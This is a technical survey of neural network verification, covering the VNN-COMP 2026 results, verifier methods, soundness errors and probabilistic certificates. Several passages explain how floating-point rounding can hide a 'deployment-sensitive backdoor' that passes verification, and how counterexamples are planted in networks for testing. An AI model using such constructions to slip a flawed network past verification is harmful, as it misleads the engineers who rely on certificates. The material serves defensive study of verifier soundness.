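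Once branch and bound starts, the optimised slopes take up the most memory, according to the paper, because each case needs its own slopes while all cases share the same weights. The number of cases depends on how many unstable neurons the verifier has to split, so for linear bounds too, the computing resources needed depend mainly on unstable neurons.

A MILP needs one binary variable for each unstable neuron. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took about 40 times as long per image when there were about four and a half times as many unstable neurons.

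### VNN-COMP 2026

The best current evidence comes from VNN-COMP 2026, where 13 tools competed. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. A benchmark entered this track if at least half of the participants voted for it.

Each team chose one of three rented machines that cost the same. Ten teams chose one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor, and three, including nnenum's, chose one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. Teams earned no bonus for speed, but they had to finish within time limits set by whoever proposed the benchmark. The limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of about 20 minutes for VGG16.

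The organisers added up each tool's points on a benchmark, including the penalties for wrong answers, and then scaled the totals so that the best tool received 100. The highest possible score was therefore 2,400. All benchmarks count equally, so the 12 problems of cersyve matter as much as the 1,080 of safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Main technique | Proven | Violated | Score |
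|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2344.0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | mixed | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1813.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 1725.5 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 1149.5 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 878 | 898 | 1055.5 |
| 7 | Bright | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,026 | 1,022 | 1000.5 |
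| 8 | n2v | star sets | 632 | 1,045 | 984.5 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds, no branching | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 683 | 695 | 489.3 |

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. n2v is a new Python version of NNV from the same group at Vanderbilt University.

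A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a tool handles large networks badly. nnenum lost most of its points on safeNLP to penalties, and a tool gets no points for a benchmark it doesn't enter. CORA has results on only 13 of the 24 benchmarks, but it averaged 81 points on those. In 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues reported on a regular track of 16 benchmarks, CORA entered 14 and averaged 71. Its share of the maximum score fell from 62% in 2025 to 44%, even though its average rose. The benchmarks also changed, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

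### Results from ACAS Xu to VGG16

The next table gives the results on five benchmarks of increasing size. As before, "139 + 47" means 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and a dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | Problems | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 13,000 | 5 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 137 + 47 | 130 + 47 | 80 + 38 | 139 + 44 |
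| Collins RUL | 62 | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 0 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 + 33 | 88 + 31 | – | 93 + 12 | 0 + 32 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 + 38 | 75 + 35 | – | 80 + 10 | 0 + 35 | – |
| VGG16 | 18 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 + 0 | 15 + 0 | – | – | – | – |

On ACAS Xu, most tools decided nearly every problem. On the Collins RUL networks, which estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, every tool in the table proved all 45 properties that hold. CORA missed the 17 counterexamples there because of a weakness in its search for violations, not in its zonotopes.

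The tools differ much more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which use residual networks with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and allow 100 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet problems, while PyRAT decided 59.5% and 55%. CORA entered both benchmarks but has no listed result, which in this report means it timed out on every problem.

NNV's 93 and 80 proofs are surprising, since n2v proved nothing on either benchmark. NNV itself proved nothing on a benchmark of smaller, fully connected image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties. NNV probably obtained the 93 and 80 proofs with its probabilistic mode, which is for networks that are too large for its star sets. This mode runs the network on random samples from the input set and uses the outputs to build a region that should contain a new random output with a chosen probability.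 The computation it needs depends on how long the network takes to run, not on the number of unstable neurons. But it can miss a rare counterexample, so it is not sound in the sense used here. Ladner and colleagues don't break NNV's results down by mode, so many of its 1,028 proofs may be only probabilistic.

The 18 problems on VGG16 range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all of them and PyRAT proved 15, while NNV, n2v and nnenum entered but decided none. StarV's developers had claimed in 2025 that no other tool could verify VGG16 with up to 3,000 attacked pixels. Linear bounds now handle the same network with even more pixels varying, though the sizes of the perturbations may differ.

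### Why the number of parameters predicts so little

α,β-CROWN did better on VGG16 than on the CIFAR-100 networks, although VGG16 has about 40 times as many parameters. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16, but none of the 68 true properties in lsnc_relu, the quadrotor benchmark, whose network has only 275 parameters. The half-minute time limit for lsnc_relu explains part of the difference, but that is a long time for such a small network, so the number of parameters cannot be what made these problems hard.

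The small network from the earlier sections shows how much the input set matters, even when the weights stay the same. In a box around (0, 0), both neurons are unstable for every e above 0. In a box around (−1, 0), both weighted sums are at most −1 + 2e, so for e up to 1/2 both neurons are inactive and the margin is exactly 1. Interval bounds are enough to prove this without splitting any neurons.

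The MetaRoom benchmark has very narrow input sets. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and the properties allow the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a tiny angle. The largest network has 7.4 million parameters, about twice as many as the largest CIFAR-100 network. Even so, n2v proved 91 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 93, NNV 92 and CORA 90. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and n2v none. The narrow sets may not be the only reason n2v did better on MetaRoom, because the networks there are also much shallower.

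Verifiers can also handle wide input sets if the sets have few dimensions. The TLLVerifyBench networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but just two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT decided all 32 problems, and CORA decided 31. With only two inputs, it is practical to cut the input set into a great many small pieces. The same applies to the cGAN benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. α,β-CROWN decided 20 of its 21 problems.

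In many of the Collins RUL problems, the robustness property varies only 2 to 16 of the network's 400 or more inputs. This helps to explain why star-set tools did so well there.

It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. ReluSplitter, from the group behind NeuralSAT, does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum z lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active and outputs z. The expression

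2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. At z = 2 the triangle relaxation allows this expression to take any value from 1.5 to 2.5, although its true value is 2. A verifier now has to accept this error or split neurons that the original network didn't have.

The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter problems, some with the original networks and some with altered ones that have more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN decided all 120, PyRAT 94 and NNV 57. The altered networks had three times the time limit, and the published totals combine both kinds, so we can't tell how much the extra unstable neurons affected each tool's results.

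### Training and the limit of complete verification

Training also affects how many neurons are unstable. The CIFAR-100 networks were easier to verify than ordinary networks of their size would be, because their designers used CROWN bounds during training. Researchers who train for certification give up some accuracy to get a network that a verifier can handle.

But even networks trained this way can be too hard. Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers with MTL-IBP, a method that combines a loss on attacked images with one based on interval bounds. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

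| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

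In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, or about 5%. These timeouts alone amount to 35 days of computing.

The larger radius on CIFAR-10 led to fewer timeouts despite the wider input set, probably because each network was trained for its own radius. Training for 8/255 makes the network much easier to verify, but its accuracy is 57% instead of 84%. For a fixed network, widening the input set can't reduce the number of unstable neurons.

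The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the other. But if every image that timed out is robust, the figures rise to 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the other. The wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 problems. For each network, he chose two problems that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that had timed out. Within the competition's limit of about six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. NNV and n2v found a few counterexamples but no proofs. If anything, the selection worked against α,β-CROWN, which had already timed out on 18 of the problems.

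### How far linear bounds get without branching

Neither CNN-Cert nor the 2017 code for maximum resilience took part in the competition. The nearest stand-in for CNN-Cert is SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It never splits the problem into cases. Since α-CROWN optimises its slopes and CNN-Cert does not, SuperSimple should give tighter bounds than CNN-Cert.

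SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved only 544 properties, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN (1,982) and about half as many as NNV (1,028). A simple attack can therefore find most of the violations, but most of the proofs require a stronger method than linear bounds alone.

The 27% figure somewhat understates what SuperSimple can prove. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, but the designers of these benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so this result doesn't show that linear bounds fail on every image in these data sets. They filtered the vision transformer benchmark in a similar way. The three benchmarks account for 389 of α,β-CROWN's proofs. Without them, SuperSimple proved 34% as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

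SuperSimple did best on a benchmark of malware classifiers, whose networks have up to 1.5 million parameters. It decided 149 of the 150 problems, more than PyRAT, CORA or NNV. On ACAS Xu, whose networks are about a hundredth of that size, it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. Many ACAS Xu properties cover large input regions, where linear bounds become loose unless the verifier splits the regions. With a CNN-Cert-style method, a large network with small perturbations can therefore be easier to verify than a tiny controller with a wide operating range.

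None of the 13 tools can stand in for maximum resilience. Several, including α,β-CROWN, Bright and Vibecheck, can use a MILP solver, but none relies on one for whole networks. The most recent direct evidence is the experiment by Liao and colleagues, in which a full MILP was much slower than α,β-CROWN on a network with only 500 hidden neurons. Computing maximum resilience over all inputs would be even harder.

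### Why the ranking does not isolate the methods

The competition compares tools, most of which combine several methods. Vibecheck, the extreme case, uses all three approaches. It decided 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, but nobody has published how many each technique decided.

Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University developed it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They also entered nnenum, which finished eleventh. Both tools use star sets, so the difference between second and eleventh place must come from the other techniques, the graphics processor and the range of networks each supports.

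Some of α,β-CROWN's advantage over NNV's star sets may come from hardware, because α,β-CROWN runs almost entirely on the graphics processor. NNV ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but only its probabilistic mode can use one. Its star sets ran on 32 virtual processors, although the team could have rented 64 for the same price.

Teams may also tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's developers choose the sequence of algorithms according to the network and the input set, while NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

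α,β-CROWN would have won even without the seven of the 24 benchmarks that its own team proposed, because it received the full 100 points on each of the other 17. Those seven account for about half of its lead over PyRAT, but they also include the only three on which it missed the top score.

### An experiment that would compare the methods

To isolate the effect of each method, researchers would need one verifier in which they can change only the step that computes bounds. They would compare approximate stars, zonotopes, linear bounds and MILP while keeping the attack, the splitting order and the hardware the same. Vibecheck might be a good starting point because it already contains all four methods, so researchers could enable one at a time. Repeating the tests without a graphics processor would show how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

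The researchers would then change one property of the problem at a time:

- the width of the network, with the same training method
- the radius of the box
- the number of inputs that vary, from ten pixels to the whole image
- the number of unstable neurons, using ReluSplitter so that the function stays the same

Researchers comparing these approaches would record the number of unstable neurons, the memory used and the time to a proof for each run. They should also use several time limits, from a minute to a few hours, since an exact method may need longer to produce useful results.

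If the earlier explanation of running times is right, additional unstable neurons should slow down star sets and MILP immediately, but linear bounds only when the verifier has to branch. Adding parameters without changing the number of unstable neurons should slow every method moderately. If star sets still performed worse than the other methods on problems with few unstable neurons and few varying inputs, the cause would be something else, such as the linear programming software.

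### Transformers and larger models

All of these networks are far smaller than a modern language model. The vision transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is 100,000 times larger than the bigger one. The benchmark's designers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced one type of normalisation with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even at a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties.

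Apart from their size, transformers are difficult to verify because their attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and a product is harder to bound than a ReLU. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, their product at (0, 0) is 0, but the smallest convex region containing the graph of the product allows any value from −1 to 1 there. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes the relaxation error, but splitting the ranges of x and y at zero still leaves an interval of width 1/2 in the middle of each of the four pieces, so a verifier may have to keep splitting the same product.

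Researchers are working on both problems. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) address the precision of transformer verification in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. In ZonoGPT, another 2026 project, NeuralSAT's developers aim to represent sets of values in large GPT models.

Object detectors are closer to what current tools can handle, but only in simplified form. For one benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one predicted box still identifies the object after the perturbation. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems, PyRAT for 50 and SuperSimple for 8. Tumlin and colleagues consider exact verification infeasible for networks that label every pixel of a medical image, so they use NNV's probabilistic mode.

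## How far a verdict can be trusted

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust a proof once software carries out the mathematics. One could trust exact methods more because their answers are definite, or simple bounds more because less can go wrong in them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of guarantees the safety of the network that actually runs.

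### What each verdict means when it is correct

Even without software errors, the approaches do not promise the same thing:

| Method | If it succeeds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | The property holds on the whole input set | The method returns inputs that violate it, or times out and shows nothing |
| Approximate stars, zonotopes | The property holds on the whole input set | Nothing follows |
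| CNN-Cert | No perturbation of this one input below the certified radius changes its class | Nothing follows about larger perturbations |
| Maximum resilience | Φ is the largest bound that is safe for every qualifying input | After a timeout, only the solver's bounds on Φ hold |
| DeepGO | The output range is correct to within a tolerance, if the Lipschitz constant is valid | With a constant that is only an estimate, nothing is certain |

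A failed proof does not show that a network is unsafe. On the small network, CNN-Cert and the approximate star both fail to prove safety at 0.4, where the network is safe, and at 0.6, where it is not. To show that a network is unsafe, an engineer needs a counterexample, which is much easier to check than a proof.

### Rounding, and the network that actually runs

Most proofs treat weights and sums as real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation, to about 7 significant digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision. The order of operations can therefore change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in double precision because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it comes to 1. In single precision, 2²⁴ is large enough to cause the same problem.

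Floating-point rounding makes it possible to build a network that passes verification and fails in use. For example, the constant 1 in the small network's margin can be replaced with s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In real arithmetic s is 1, so the verifier correctly proves that the robustness radius at (0, 0) is still 1/2. But a machine that computes s from left to right in single precision gets 0. The margin it computes is then −h1 − h2, which is never positive.

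Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden part they called a deployment-sensitive backdoor. The precision or order of operations on a particular machine triggers it, whatever the input. None of the verifiers they tested bounded the deployed networks' behavior.

Earlier attacks mostly targeted the verifiers' arithmetic. Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in a MILP solver. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for inputs that disprove the claims of complete verifiers, without having to alter the network. When they could choose the network's weights or architecture, they could also make CROWN give wrong results. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

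MILP solvers can also err because they accept binary variables that are only close to 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and the encoding uses M = 10,000, the constraint h ≤ M·b lets a neuron output 0.1 even though its b counts as 0. Such an error can produce a false counterexample, which running the network once on that input will reveal. If rounding instead makes the solver discard a real counterexample, it produces a false proof, which no equally simple check can detect.

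### Outward rounding and other replies

The usual defence against rounding error is outward rounding. If the computer cannot represent a bound exactly, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the real value always stays between them.

In single precision, outward rounding puts 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and s between 0 and 2. This interval contains both the real value, 1, and the value the machine computes, 0, so the verifier does not certify the altered network. But a verifier that works in double precision, or subtracts before it adds, gets exactly 1 and certifies the network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always bounds the real-valued result. It also bounds the machine's result if the verifier is given the order of operations that makes that result smallest or largest.

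On parallel hardware, the order of operations can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound in such an environment, "despite explicit claims" of soundness.

PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but in their description for Ladner and colleagues they limit the claim to CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition and on one with a GPU in 2026, so the guarantee may not cover all of its 2026 results.

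Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in memory. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where developers can bound the rounding error, as a way to verify deployed networks soundly. Jia and Rinard likewise suggest quantised networks, which store numbers with few bits. The verification tool NNV3 can certify the effect of rounding the weights, but Tumlin and colleagues say that it does not yet model networks that run in fixed-point arithmetic.

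How much rounding errors matter depends on who made the network. If nobody has tampered with it, they are usually tiny compared with the margin. At e = 0.3 the small network's margin is at least 0.4, so an error in the seventh digit cannot change the classification. The margin approaches zero near the robustness radius, so the last digits of an "exact" radius are the least reliable. Because CNN-Cert's bound is loose, its radius of 1/3 leaves a true margin of at least 1/3, which happens to protect it against rounding errors. These margins don't protect against a backdoor, because its designer can make the deployed network differ from the verified one by any amount.

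### When two tools disagree

In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. If another tool claims to have proved the same property, the burden of proof lies with the tool that reports the violation. Until 2026, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, because different programs round differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the input set, so the organisers could accept a counterexample to a property that holds exactly as written.

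Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it, using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on an ordinary processor. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample overturns any opposing proof. If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but opposing proofs stand.

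Suppose the small network's box has half-width 0.49998. The margin then never falls below 0.00004, so the property holds. The point (0.50003, 0) has a negative margin, but the organisers would reject it because it lies outside the box. They would accept (0.49998, 0) as a counterexample within the tolerance and give it full points, even though they would also give full points to a tool that proved the property. However, the tool with the correct proof would no longer lose 150 points because of the wrong answer.

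Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run is also subject to rounding, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid on one machine and invalid on another. Using a fixed software version makes the decision reproducible, but it may still be wrong for some machines.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. The following table breaks their totals for the regular track down by benchmark:

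| Tool | Incorrect or missing | Correct answers | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
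| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had no such errors. The quality of the individual program seems to matter more than the method, since error counts vary widely among tools with similar approaches. Among star-set tools, nnenum had 58 errors and NNV had none. Among tools that use linear bounds and branch and bound, α,β-CROWN had one and Bright had none, while NeuralSAT, which also relies on linear bounds, had 94.

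The table does not show how many of the errors were false proofs. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, which made the counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is much less dangerous than certifying an unsafe network. On safeNLP, which has 662 known violations, NeuralSAT supplied valid counterexamples for 573. Its 86 errors could be false proofs among the other 89, or reports of violations without a valid counterexample.

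Either error can arise on the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logical formulas whose answers its designer knew in advance. A counterexample must consist of exact zeros and ones. An attack that stops at 0.999 misses it, and a bound that rounding has pushed slightly above zero can wrongly rule it out. Either of these failures could account for SuperSimple's 14 errors.

A low error count is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers normally learn of a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and declares the property proven if these stay within the limits. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox was still credited with 204 proofs and had only two errors. On the cGAN benchmark it was credited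 with nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

A better test uses networks with known flaws. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 small networks to contain a total of 206 counterexamples that ordinary attacks cannot find. A verifier that reports a proof of a property that one of these counterexamples violates must contain an error.

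To hide a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues first chose a random point near the edge of the box around a training input. They then trained the network to misclassify that point but classify all other points in the box correctly. They wanted the wrong class to score only slightly higher than the correct one at the chosen point, because a larger margin would make the point easier for an attack to find. To keep the other points correctly classified, they attacked the network repeatedly during training and kept the last 300 perturbations for each input, so that later training would not undo earlier corrections. Afterwards, they ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample that these attacks found.

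In a test of four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per problem, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims. α,β-CROWN gave ten false proofs when it split neurons and seven when it split inputs, and NeuralSAT gave ten and four, respectively. All of these false proofs were on networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, mostly on vision transformers.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image, and the library treated every step as equal to the window's width. With any other step size, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used Gurobi's quadratic solver but did not find the exact cause.

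The shared bug also weakens the usual argument that a result is reliable if several verifiers agree on it. SuperSimple builds on the auto_LiRPA library too, so a new error there could affect three tools in the 2026 competition at once.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with two other networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples, with one error, and NeuralSAT had eight errors. Five tools each proved 14 properties, which suggests that the other 46 are false. α,β-CROWN could evidently now find the hidden counterexamples, although its team proposed the benchmark and may have known better than others how to search for them. PyRAT found 7 counterexamples, and CORA found none.

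A verifier that passes such a test may still be unsound, because the planted counterexamples cover only certain layers and settings. A tool that always returns "unknown" would also pass, which is one reason to include problems without a planted counterexample, to check whether the tool can prove anything.

### Two hundred proofs that nobody could check

The most doubtful result of 2026 comes from the vision transformer benchmark. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved. The next best tools were α,β-CROWN with 123, Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. ACT received the full 100 points for the benchmark and α,β-CROWN 61.5.

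No tool produced a counterexample to any of the 200 properties. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems, where a tool claims to have proved a false property.

ACT's other results make it hard to believe that it has a better way to bound attention layers, though it may. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers it proved 2, while SuperSimple proved 21 without any branching. There is also a precedent for doubt. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2023 version of Marabou claimed 100% on the vision transformer benchmark of that year's competition, but the claims turned out to be unsound because of an external solver.

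As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. This can catch a badly wrong bound, but not one that is wrong only for rare inputs. Without ACT's result, the other tools would gain points on this benchmark, but the overall ranking would not change.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could supply evidence for its proofs, as it already does for counterexamples. A proof-producing verifier records the steps of its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to search for the proof.

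For the small network at e = 2/5, the evidence is short. The verifier has to show that h1 + h2 is less than 1, and it can use the three cases from branch and bound:

| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons active | 2 × (x1 ≤ 2/5) | h1 + h2 = 2·x1 ≤ 4/5 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | (x1 ≤ 2/5) + (x2 ≤ 2/5) | h1 + h2 = x1 + x2 ≤ 4/5 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 2/5, plus half of x1 ≤ 2/5 and half of −x2 ≤ 2/5 | h1 + h2 = h2 ≤ 4/5 |

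The checker verifies that the cases cover everything, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. The multipliers can come from a fast, imprecise calculation on a graphics processor. Any non-negative multipliers give a true inequality, so bad rounding in one can make a proof fail but cannot make a false proof pass.

Proving a verdict takes more work as the search grows. Every case needs its own list of multipliers, so a search that ends in a million cases produces a million lists. In a deeper network, the bounds on hidden neurons need evidence too, and exact fractions take longer to add than rounded numbers. Developers also have to build proof production into each verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to one base verifier and cannot test most others.

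Ladner and colleagues note that research on proof generation is growing but describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Entrants in the 2026 competition did not have to produce any, so its results do not show how much extra time and storage proofs require.

A checked proof would probably expose errors like the one in auto_LiRPA, if the checker reads the network correctly. It would not expose the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, because a proof in exact arithmetic applies to the real-valued network, and the deployed network still rounds its calculations.

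### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Some methods replace proof with sampling, and their guarantees are a different kind of claim.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, certifies a modified classifier. This smoothed classifier adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

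σ · q(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Here q(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift cannot turn a large majority into a minority.

The method can only estimate p. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, because a smaller p would make such agreement very unlikely. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then about 0.62.

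The smoothed classifier's certificate does not carry over to the original network. A network with a single input might be wrong only inside a spike two millionths wide, like the one three neurons produced in the first section. Noise with σ = 0.25 lands in the spike at most about three times in a million, so the smoothed classifier's prediction is unaffected and its certificate is correct. But someone who knows where the spike is can still fool the original network.

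Conformal reachability, NNV's probabilistic mode, keeps the original network but weakens the claim about its outputs. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the model's errors on fresh calibration samples, and enlarges the model's reachable set to allow for them. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 calibration samples for each property. Their guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of calibration samples, the enlarged set has at least a 99.9% probability of containing the network's output for a new random input.

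The number of samples fits a simple calculation. If 0.1% of outputs lay outside the set, the chance of seeing at most one of them in 9,230 samples would be just under 0.1%. If the method allowed no samples outside the set, 6,905 would be enough to keep that chance below 0.1%.

Tumlin and colleagues tested this on three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, with perturbations of 1/255. All three passed, in about two minutes each.

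For the small network, inputs with a negative margin make up just under 0.1% of the area of a box of half-width 0.501, which is slightly larger than the robustness radius. A set that contains only positive margins can therefore meet the 99.9% coverage requirement even though the network is not robust on this box.

With many inputs, the dangerous region can be far smaller. If a counterexample needs each of ten pixels to lie in the top tenth of its range, uniform sampling hits it on average once in ten billion tries. An attacker who follows the network's gradient may reach it in a few steps. Conformal reachability can be useful when inputs come from the sampling distribution, as with random sensor noise. Neither method rules out a rare adversarial input to the original network.

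### What would settle the question

The doubt about ACT could be tested almost immediately. The version of SoundnessBench that Zhou and colleagues published includes two vision transformers with ten hidden counterexamples each. They did not test ACT, and it did not enter the 2026 version. If ACT reported proofs on these 20 problems, its 200 proofs would lose most of their credibility. If it returned "unknown" on all 20 and still proved properties of similar transformers without planted counterexamples, the 200 proofs would be worth examining more closely.

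For the other tools, the organisers could publish false proofs separately from missing counterexamples. They could also score the tools' results on problems with planted counterexamples against the known answers. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers in future competitions.

A stronger test would require a checkable proof for every "proven" verdict on a few benchmarks and record the extra time and storage. Star sets, linear bounds and MILP could all use the same checker. If most proofs passed without taking too much time or storage, it would matter much less which approach produced them. Frequent failures from one approach would finally provide evidence that its verdicts deserve less trust.

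Testing whether a certificate holds for the deployed network requires a separate experiment. Researchers could run certified networks, including some with the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, on machines that differ in numerical precision and order of operations. They could then repeat this with fixed-point versions, which should give identical outputs on every machine. A verifier that models the fixed-point arithmetic exactly should reject every network whose backdoor becomes active under that arithmetic.
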